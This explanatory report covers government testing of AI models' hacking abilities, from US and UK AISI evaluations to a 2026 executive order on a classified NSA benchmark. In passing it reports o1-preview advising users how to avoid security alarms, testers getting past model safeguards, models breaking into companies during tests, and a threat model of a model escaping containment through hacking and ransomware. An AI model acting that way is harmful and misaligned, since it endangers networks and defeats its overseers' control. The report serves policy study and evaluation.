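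US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported in December that cyber experts from two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, joined US AISI's own experts in reading transcripts of the models' attempts in the o1 test. The experts gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the Cybench tasks were, and on how well the models might do in real operations. US AISI published the models' scores but not these opinions.

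Having NSA reviewers read the transcripts was a sensible way to use people with clearances. The tasks were public and the transcripts contained no secrets, so the institute could share them freely. The reviewers could compare the transcripts with their knowledge of real operations and give a judgement without revealing how they had reached it. But readers outside government received only the evidence that needed no inside knowledge.

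On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks, including every task that any other model had solved and three cryptography tasks that none of them had. On the British tasks it scored slightly below Claude, though mostly within the margin of error. Neither model was clearly better at hacking, and which one scored higher depended on the tasks.

The British results also give two different figures for the share of apprentice tasks that o1 solved, 46% in the summary and 36% of 13 tasks in the detailed results. Six out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%. The detailed results also give 36% as o1's score for finding flaws at apprentice level, so somebody may have copied that number into the wrong sentence. The discrepancy matters because o1 equalled the best existing model if the correct figure is 46%, but fell behind it if the figure is 36%.

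The institutes received a version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their software to compensate, but UK AISI still wrote that it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. An earlier version, o1-preview, had warned users when a technique might trigger a security alarm and advised them how to avoid this, a skill that the scores did not capture. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same.

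### From "Safety" to "Security"

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime.

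A UK ministerial statement named the institute's partners as the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the national security community, including the NCSC. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

The new name changed little for cyber testing, because cyber offence had been one of the institute's two priorities on misuse for a year and the NCSC was already a partner. It mattered more for other subjects. In 2023 DSIT had planned tests for discrimination, psychological harm and effects on democracy, but none of these appeared among the reasons for the new name. Some of that research continued. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) mentioned a 2025 institute study which found that chatbots could change people's political opinions.

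The UK institute gained no power to regulate companies, which still worries critics, but its connection with GCHQ became closer. In 2023, GCHQ's director was one of seven advisers. By May 2026, the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a top AI officer at GCHQ.

The American institute had also moved beyond scoring models by then. OpenAI said its work with the two governments had grown to include searching its products for security flaws, which the company then fixed quickly. That work protects AI systems and does not measure how well they hack.

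### How far the scores have moved

The 2024 scores are now out of date. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly. The advance on the 46% score from December 2024 is larger than it looks, because each model then had ten chances at every task.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of UK AISI's expert-level tasks. On the institute's scale, an expert is a veteran with deep knowledge of several areas of security. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025, according to Ben's Bites' *Cybersecurity analysis*. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models struggled with anything much harder than school exercises.

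By then single tasks were too easy to separate the best models, so UK AISI had built cyber ranges, which are imitation networks where an attacker must complete a long series of steps. The institute's evaluation of Mythos, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a progression from questioning chatbots in 2023 to capture-the-flag tasks and then to these ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

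A month after the first Mythos results, a model completed the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", for the first time, succeeding in three of ten attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that scores had also improved between versions of the same model, as well as between models. A pre-release test can therefore become outdated without the developer announcing anything new.

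UK AISI also measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The institute did not know whether this was the start of a faster trend, and two models are too few to tell.

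Even these scores may be too low, because newer models benefit more from extra computing. In the 2024 test, halving the number of turns Claude could take lowered its success rate on Cybench by less than 1%. UK AISI later found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens would record those tasks as failures, even though a state with a large budget would let the model continue.

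In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the successor to US AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was already available online, and Moonshot planned to release its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone could download and run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before the deadline for that release.

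| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any code (of 41) | 0 | 20 on average |

The second row comes from ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The testers tell the model about each flaw and measure how far it gets towards taking control. The best American models took control using about half of the flaws, although in 2024 the NCSC had expected such work to depend on human experts.

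Kimi K3 was far behind, but it completed all of "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts. Four models whose weights are not public had already done so, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2, the best model with public weights a month earlier, which reached step 11 on average.

### Defenders, users and intent

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, such as that of the invented haulage company Brackwell Freight, if someone told it to and gave it a way in. A model that scores poorly compared with the best models could still be very useful to criminals. If a gang already had stolen passwords for 500 networks as weak as the practice one, a success rate of one in ten would give the gang about 50 victims.

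This estimate is too high because real networks differ from the range. The range has no staff watching for intruders and no security software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The range's builders also made sure that a route to the end exists, whereas a real network may not have one. A model that noisily tries every way in could do well on the range but be caught within minutes at a bank. However, AI models have since broken into real organisations that did not notice, so the lack of defenders is less unrealistic than it sounds.

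The tests also measure a model working alone, while most attackers in 2024 used AI as an assistant. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it wanted to run uplift studies with people, because automated tasks could not show how much a model helped a real attacker. A model that failed a task might still greatly help an expert who needed only one missing idea, while one that solved it might be of little use to a novice who would not know what to ask for.

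A score also doesn't show whether anyone will use a model to attack. In the 2026 comparison, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would first have to get around those safeguards. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a way past the protections of every system it had tested, but the time it needed to find a method that worked on nearly any request had risen from minutes to several hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop the testers from using it to attack, so a criminal gang might reasonably choose it over a stronger American model.

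## The 2026 order that made the NSA judge of AI cyber capability

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which AI models have advanced hacking abilities. The British and American testing institutes had published their methods and most of their scores, but the NSA's benchmark and the score that makes a model subject to the order are secret. The government asks companies to hand over such models before release, though the order does not require it.

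### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, which had led most testing under President Biden, and the order does not mention Commerce's testing body, CAISI.

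The order then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read strictly, this means the choice of threshold, because that is all the previous sentence tells anyone to determine. DiMolfetta takes it to mean the decision about each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, which is probably what the White House intended. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

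The same departments had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

Section 3 ends with a clause that prevents officials from using the section as the legal basis for a licence. They can still restrict a model under another law, so the clause is narrower than the ban DiMolfetta described on any mandatory licence or approval for new models. The order's closing provisions also rule out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under this clause alone.

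### One model's path through the process

Suppose a fictional American company, Fennimore, finishes training a model called Tern on 1 October. It plans to give Tern to selected security companies on 15 November and release it to the public on 15 December. The early access is meant to let the security companies repair software before criminals have a similar tool.

Fennimore asks the government whether Tern is covered. The NSA sets Tern 100 secret hacking tasks, with a secret threshold of 60. Tern completes 62, and the director declares it a covered frontier model. The order requires agencies to share their assessments only "as appropriate", so Fennimore might learn Tern's score or only the result. Hickok (2026) pointed out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a model's developers may not find out either if they lack security clearances.

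If Fennimore agrees to the next step, officials can use Tern from 16 October. The order counts the 30-day preview back from the release to trusted partners, so the government would first see Tern 60 days before the public does. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* instead described the preview as 30 days before publication.

Officials might spend the 30 days running more tests or using Tern to search for flaws in the government's own software. Fennimore and the government would then choose the trusted partners together. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might benefit, since Section 2 of the order tells CISA to help them get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien quote the researcher Jam Kraprayoon, who warned that organisations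 with small security teams would need, beyond the models themselves, tools that fit their work and skilled people to install them.

If the NSA found on day 20 that Tern could shut down a power station, section 3 would not let it stop the release. It could ask Fennimore to wait, or another part of the government could use a different law. If Fennimore had never contacted the government, the NSA could not have tested Tern until it was on sale. The agency could then have bought access like any other customer and applied the label.

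| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director making the final choice | No | Nothing |
| Label of "covered frontier model" | NSA's director | No | Nothing, unless someone announces it |
| Government access for up to 30 days | Developer | Yes | The time limit, but not the other terms |
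| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government | Yes | No criteria |

### How 90 days became 30

An earlier version of the order had a 90-day preview. Trump publicly rejected that version in May, a few hours before he was due to sign it. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported no sign of agreement between the administration's factions and suggested that the order might return in a weaker form.

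David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, reportedly led the opposition to the original text. When Trump signed the new one, Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part "without delaying new model releases".

Fennimore's dates show what he meant. A 30-day preview fits into the six weeks between the end of Tern's training and its release to security companies. A 90-day preview before the same release would have had to begin on 17 August, before Tern existed, so Fennimore would have had to delay the release by six weeks, to 30 December. That delay matters to a company whose competitors release new models every few months.

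The day after the signing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Sen. Mark Warner that the order struck "a very good balance" and disputed that the administration had scaled it back from earlier drafts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent may have had other parts of the text in mind, but Sacks had publicly celebrated the cut from 90 days to 30.

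The shorter preview limits what testers can learn. Theo Bearman, another researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. An automated benchmark can produce a score in 30 days, but a study of how much a model helps human hackers would be hard to finish in that time because it needs volunteers, training and a comparison group.

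### A test on classified systems

By April 2026, before the order was issued, the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that Anthropic had judged too good at hacking to sell, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the time, the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models.

In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a planned contract to use Anthropic's technology for classified work. Officials said the contract would prevent the model from being used on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted it to be a template for other companies. The newspaper also reported that the intelligence agencies were short of the newest chips because they had not budgeted enough for buildings to house them. The shortage could also limit secret testing, since the NSA needs classified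 computers to run a company's model on classified tasks.

On 11 June, Warner made the most alarming public statement about the NSA's findings. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks, and that he had heard this from Gen. Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. Warner receives secret briefings as the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he was speaking at an open, webcast hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. *AI and the American Dream* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), the official hearing page, lists four witnesses, from a technology industry association and three research organisations. None of them worked for the NSA, so none was in a position to confirm or correct his account.

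Two later accounts make the result sound less dramatic. The Economist's defence editor wrote that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relays the editor's account, which describes the work as a controlled exercise by the government's own testers on internal networks. In an Associated Press report carried by WGAU, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an official said Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

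In all three accounts, Mythos quickly found weaknesses in very sensitive systems, but the accounts differ on whether it broke into them. The difference is large because a flaw may not give a tester access, and a real intruder would first have to reach an internal network where the NSA's testers already had permission to work. The accounts come from unnamed officials or from one senator's memory of a conversation, and the NSA has published no record of the exercise. The cautious version is more likely to be right because it comes from officials who were correcting Warner's claim, though they also had a reason to play down a weakness in their own networks.

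### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration issued a compulsory one directing Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, but said the security concern behind the order did not justify the order.

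More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to reverse the decision. In their letter, quoted by the Associated Press, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, the restriction took a useful tool away from defenders while attackers could still get a similar one elsewhere.

The NSA was among those who lost access. Some of its analysts learned on 19 June that they could no longer use Mythos 5, Defense One reported, though the agency may have kept access to earlier versions. Its testers had been using Mythos only as participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

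The episode also showed that the licensing clause gives developers little protection, because the government could use export controls to take a model off the market without a licensing system. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, suggested that members of Congress consider how such actions would affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme. A developer might cooperate to avoid similar treatment, or it might decline to take part for fear that officials who learn more about a model will find more reasons to restrict it.

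### A framework for selected readers

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework had been completed by its 1 August deadline. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Interest in these details was high because Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies during testing.

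The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, but the framework is not. It covers matters including confidentiality, protection of companies' designs, and the choice of trusted partners. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted the official's reason for not publishing it: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that they and Meta had not seen the details of the final version before a White House briefing on 4 August. People familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble tests already under way.

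Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the framework's details. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and the British government did not answer questions about it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) likewise described rules known only to select companies.

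Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would be exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption spares smaller developers, but it leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A company can still switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June.

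By September, the framework's secrecy was itself in dispute. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the framework published, and noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The advantage in Stan's title is that a large company that knows the rules can plan its releases around them, while a new competitor has to decide whether to join a scheme it has not read. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

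Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. DiMolfetta noted that this did not show that the programme was working or that any company had supplied a model through it. Access to all models would also go well beyond the order, which offers early access only to models above the threshold. Kosiba was speaking partly as a customer, since he also described how the NSA was adopting AI for its own work and promised that people would check that this work complied with the law.

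### The report of rejected models

Under section 3 of the order, the NSA can label a model and ask to see it, but it cannot reject one. If VandeHei was right in December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", officials were doing something the order does not provide for.

The phrase could describe officials declining to buy a model for government use, persuading a company to postpone a release, or threatening it with some other law. The "several" models may also include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the administration had made Anthropic withdraw in June. If so, less of the claim is new than it seems. VandeHei did not give enough detail to tell which of these possibilities is correct.

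He gives a more specific account of the codebreaking mathematics that officials asked AI companies to pause, and it shows a gap in the order. The companies had not broken any widely used encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the NSA issued a public warning about encryption sooner than the companies had expected.

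None of this involved a product about to go on sale, and the 30-day preview begins only when a company plans to release a model to others. On the day Trump signed the order, Joe O'Brien had pointed out that AI companies use their best models internally first, often for a long time, and may never release some of them. He wanted the NSA to include such models in its benchmark. According to VandeHei, the government instead dealt with the most sensitive case of the year through private conversations.

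VandeHei called this "smart, proactive thinking". The companies warned the government before anyone had used the discovery, which is what a testing partnership is supposed to achieve. But if officials can stop research by asking privately, outsiders can learn little about the NSA's influence from the published limits on its role.

### A label that companies cannot refuse

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, made the best-known objection on the day of the signing. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The benchmark is secret, so a company cannot see why its model passed the threshold, and the order gives the company no way to appeal.

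The order attaches no penalty to the label, and a developer might even welcome it as proof that its model is powerful. But customers could treat a covered model as dangerous, and officials who wanted to restrict a model could use the label to choose one. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes that worry reasonable.

The label is defensible because the government cannot ask for early access to the most capable models without first deciding which ones they are. Before a model is released, the decision is also less one-sided than Koopman suggested, because the NSA normally needs the developer's help to test it. His objection is stronger once a model is on sale, but a right to see the score and ask for a second test would answer much of it without giving companies a veto.

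### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. An error in the benchmark could go unnoticed because no outside expert can catch it.

Errors are likely even if everyone is honest. Suppose Tern would succeed at 57% of all tasks like those in the benchmark, just below the 60% threshold. If its successes were independent, it would still complete at least 60 of 100 tasks about 31% of the time by luck. Choosing tasks that happened to suit Tern would raise its score further. An independent team that repeated the test with new tasks could discover either error, but the NSA working alone might not check for them.

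Supporters of the arrangement can point to VandeHei's argument that no other federal agency could do the job. Rep. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. But he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

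Himes's position makes more sense than giving the NSA the whole task. The NSA's experts are probably the best judges of whether a model could help a foreign intelligence service. But CAISI has also tested leading models for hacking ability, some of them with its British counterpart, so the claim that only the NSA can test models this way is too strong. The NSA's skill also does not justify having the same official choose the threshold and apply it.

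### What outsiders cannot check

Hickok, who heads the research group CAIDP, wrote that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. She contrasted this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually examine the records. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, complained of a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" whose criteria, trusted partners and participating companies would be kept secret.

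The public also risked losing an existing source of evidence. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. But CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the pause either had exceptions or did not last.

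Hickok acknowledged that there is a good reason to keep the test questions secret. An adversary who studied them could work out which attack methods the American government can and cannot detect. A developer could also train a model on published questions, or train it to fail them, and its score would then mean little.

That argument does not justify all of the secrecy. UK AISI has kept its tasks private while publishing scores, difficulty levels and the number of attempts. The NSA could do something similar, perhaps after a delay, although even a score alone might reveal something if readers could guess the tasks. The case for hiding the framework is even weaker, because a foreign spy would learn nothing about detecting attacks from the confidentiality rules or the qualifications of a trusted partner, and the White House did not classify them.

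### The Federation of American Scientists' remedy

Mingyan (Iris) Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, published on 9 October, would keep the benchmark secret but let more people check it. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government and already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies responsible for the benchmark.

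Liu's main argument for them is that they do not depend on AI companies for money. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would have no financial stake in whether a particular model is covered. Officials with clearances would still make that decision. Liu compares the arrangement with FedRAMP, the programme under which the government authorises cloud services.

The centres would be less independent of the government. The Department of Defense pays for much of their work and also oversees the NSA, so an assessor that regularly contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. The centres could still catch technical mistakes, such as a badly chosen set of tasks. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money. The preview lasts 30 days at most, but assessors could save time by examining the benchmark in advance and repeating only the tests of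 models that score close to the threshold.

The other half of the proposal deals with trusted partners. NIST, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for early access based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or a small security company could find out whether it qualified, and whether a better-connected competitor had received access without qualifying. This part would require no secret information, and the White House could adopt it without changing the NSA's benchmark.

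## Why cyber suited government testing partnerships

By the end of 2024, the British and American governments were both testing AI models for hacking ability, and both had involved people from agencies that hack. One explanation is that these agencies were already prepared for the work. They had legal duties in cyber security, experts with security clearances, secret knowledge of how attackers operate and existing contacts with companies. They also had a use for good hacking tools themselves. This explains fairly well why the agencies took part, but much less well why governments wanted to test for hacking at all.

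### What the agencies already had

The evidence is strongest for expertise. Robert Hannigan ran GCHQ when the government created the NCSC. In *Organising a Government for Cyber* (2019), he recalled that some 15 departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role in cyber security, but only two parts of government recruited and kept experts. MI5 had a small group, and the main centre was CESG, GCHQ's information security arm.

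Expertise mattered more than legal duties. Many bodies had some responsibility for cyber security, but CESG had the experts. It had few powers and acted as a kind of consultant to other departments. Most of the money also went to the experts, with GCHQ receiving nearly 60% of a £650 million cyber programme launched by the government in 2010, or almost £390 million. Hannigan was defending an arrangement he had helped to build, but his account is more believable because he also described its failings. If he was right, any British minister who wanted to test AI models for hacking ability would have had to ask GCHQ for help or hire from industry.

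Gen. Paul Nakasone said in 2023 that the NSA's AI Security Center would be the agency's focal point for "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" (Schneier 2023, *NSA AI Security Center*). Such insights could help testers judge which hacking abilities are most dangerous. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 public hacking tasks, but only one can get from a power company's office network to the computers that run its turbines. An analyst who knows that a foreign intelligence service has been stuck at that step would consider the model that can do it much more dangerous. But Nakasone was talking about protecting AI from spies, so his statement does not show that the NSA wanted to measure AI models' hacking ability in 2023.

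The agencies' existing contacts with companies were of limited use. GCHQ had worked with telecommunications companies on blocking attacks. The NSA mostly dealt with weapons makers, and those contacts did not make it the obvious partner for an AI company. When Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the American government test their new models, they signed with US AISI, a civilian body less than a year old.

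Official documents also offer little evidence that the agencies wanted the tests to help with their own hacking. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the June 2026 order directs agencies to assess how models "might be used for both defensive and offensive cyber operations", but the order itself refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not specify whose operations officials should consider. The R Street Institute, a think tank, thought President Biden's 2024 memorandum would help American cyber operations, including offensive ones, and cited an Energy Department pilot project. But the passage it cited is about training and running AI with computers and data in several places, and does not mention hacking.

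The better evidence is the NSA's reported use of Claude Mythos in 2026 to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It shows that the NSA had a use for a model that hacks well, but cyber tests were already well established by then, so it does not show that this was why they began.

### Cyber compared with other dangers

If the agencies' advantages determined what governments tested, governments should have given the same treatment to other subjects where agencies had those advantages. In the 2024 memorandum, the White House ordered classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks within four months, but for chemical and biological risks it called only for a plan, followed by a pilot project.

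A lack of clearances cannot explain this difference. The White House gave the chemical and biological planning to the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and US AISI, and required them to consult the Department of Defense. All three departments employ many people with clearances. The Energy Department also had to prepare nuclear tests immediately.

A lack of facilities is a more plausible reason. The pilot project was supposed to provide "expertise, infrastructure, and facilities" for classified chemical and biological tests, which suggests that the Energy Department did not yet have enough of them. It did have nuclear weapons laboratories, and it had a legal advantage over companies in nuclear testing. American law restricts access to information about the design of nuclear weapons, so a company could not lawfully check on its own every answer its model gave about designing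 a bomb.

The White House also worried that other countries might see secret tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities as "offensive capability development". The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons and conducts cyber operations, but it has promised by treaty not to develop chemical or biological weapons. Russia could therefore accuse it of breaking a treaty by secretly testing whether AI can help make nerve gas, but could not make that accusation about secret hacking tests.

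This concern fits the pattern better than clearances do, because it applies to chemical and biological tests but hardly to cyber and nuclear ones. But planners also had to consider the scale and priority of the tests, the protection of secrets, and whether agencies could sustain the testing. The White House did not give a reason for the slower timetable, but the missing facilities and the fear of misunderstanding probably both contributed.

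Unclassified tests for hacking had the same timetable as those for chemical and biological weapons, and UK AISI gave both subjects priority. Cyber was therefore ahead only in classified testing.

The explanation based on the agencies' advantages fits persuasion less well. Intelligence agencies track foreign propaganda, and Britain's National Cyber Force counters it. They have cleared experts and secret knowledge of how hostile states try to influence voters, and a persuasive model could be useful for their own operations. Yet the public part of the 2024 memorandum orders no classified test of how well a model persuades people. One reason may be that a spy agency that measures political persuasion is likely to face accusations of interfering in elections, and another is that persuasion is hard to score.

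### Who named cyber first?

AI developers and researchers were writing publicly about cyber as a danger of advanced models before Nakasone announced his center or the NCSC published its forecast. This makes the agencies' interests a weaker explanation than if the agencies had raised the subject first.

In August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4. It published the results in March 2023 in the system card, a description of the model's risks, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The card lists 12 risks, including cybersecurity, privacy, disinformation and people's tendency to trust the model too much. The experts came from 13 main fields, including cybersecurity, chemistry, law and education.

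OpenAI said it had chosen the fields partly because of risks in earlier models and growing interest from users. It also admitted that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This explanation of how cyber got onto the list does not involve a security agency.

Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) listed nine dangerous abilities that developers should test for. The first was "cyber-offense", which meant finding flaws, writing exploits, making good decisions inside a network and avoiding detection. A model that helps programmers might also insert subtle bugs into their code that it could exploit later. Its 21 authors worked for AI companies, universities and research institutes, and none listed a government agency as an employer.

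Their list of dangers also included a model that escapes from its developer's control and spreads, which gave them another reason to worry about hacking. Such a model might exploit a flaw in the system that contains it, earn money through ransomware and rent computers to run copies of itself. Hacking ability therefore matters to anyone who wants to keep a model contained, even if no person misuses it.

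By September 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were on the advisory board of the British government's AI taskforce, together with the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Both researchers had already co-written a paper that raised concerns about AI-enabled hacking.

In July 2023, several AI companies voluntarily promised the American government that they would pay significant attention in their testing to five kinds of risk. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists biological, chemical and radiological risks first and cyber second. President Biden's order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used a similar sequence when it defined the powerful models that needed special attention. Its examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then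 powerful cyberattacks, then evasion of human control.

| Document | Date | Place of cyber on the list |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | March 2023 | Seventh of 12 risks |
| Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | First of nine abilities |
| White House, companies' promises | July 2023 | Second of five kinds of risk |
| White House, Biden's order | October 2023 | Second of three examples |

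Cyber was on every list but came first on only one. The order may mean little, since OpenAI warned that its categories were not a ranking and the other lists do not claim to be rankings. Officials may have discussed hacking privately with the companies, but the published record contains no evidence that security agencies put cyber on the agenda.

There was also a technical reason to mention cyber early. In 2023, Caleb Withers, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, pointed out that the leading companies had used the huge amount of code available online to train models to program, and that the same skill could help automate the search for software flaws. A company that tried to build a better programming assistant was therefore likely to make its model better at hacking too.

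The companies qualified their July 2023 promises only for cyber, saying that hacking skills could also be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Many customers would pay for a product that finds flaws in their software, whereas no company wants to advertise that its product can design a nerve agent. A company can therefore cooperate with cyber tests and use a good result to sell its product. This shared interest makes partnerships easier in cyber than in biology, where a high score only indicates danger.

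The agencies' interests may better explain why cyber stayed on the agenda. The July 2023 promises also covered societal risks such as bias and discrimination, but the British government cited security reasons when it renamed its institute in 2025, and the June 2026 order calls for a benchmark of cyber ability alone. Tests for discrimination had no supporter as powerful as the agencies with an interest in keeping the cyber tests. But models also got much better at hacking during those three years, which would have kept officials interested anyway.

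### Cheap tests and capable models

Cyber may instead have been popular because it is cheap to test. A computer can mark capture-the-flag tasks without human help. Similar methods already existed for programming and made it easier to repeat tests. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each problem in ten online programming contests. For school and university exams, however, it had to pay contractors to mark the model's essays, and it ran each written question only once because human marking was slow.

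Hacking tests can cost much less than tests that experts must mark. Suppose testers give a model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks. At $2 of computing per attempt, the whole test would cost $800. Suppose they instead ask the model for 400 written answers about biology, and an expert who charges $100 an hour spends half an hour marking each one. The marking alone would cost $20,000. Testers who repeated the test on a new model every month would face that difference each time.

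Cyber tests are also easier to run legally and safely. Testers can build a network, let a model attack it and delete everything afterwards. In biology, someone would have to follow a model's instructions for growing a dangerous virus to find out whether they work. Testers usually have to ask the model questions or use harmless substitutes instead, so they learn what it knows but not whether it could help someone make the virus.

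This explains well what the cyber tests covered, including why UK AISI left out social engineering in 2024. Phishing would have come first if the threat assessments alone had determined the tests.

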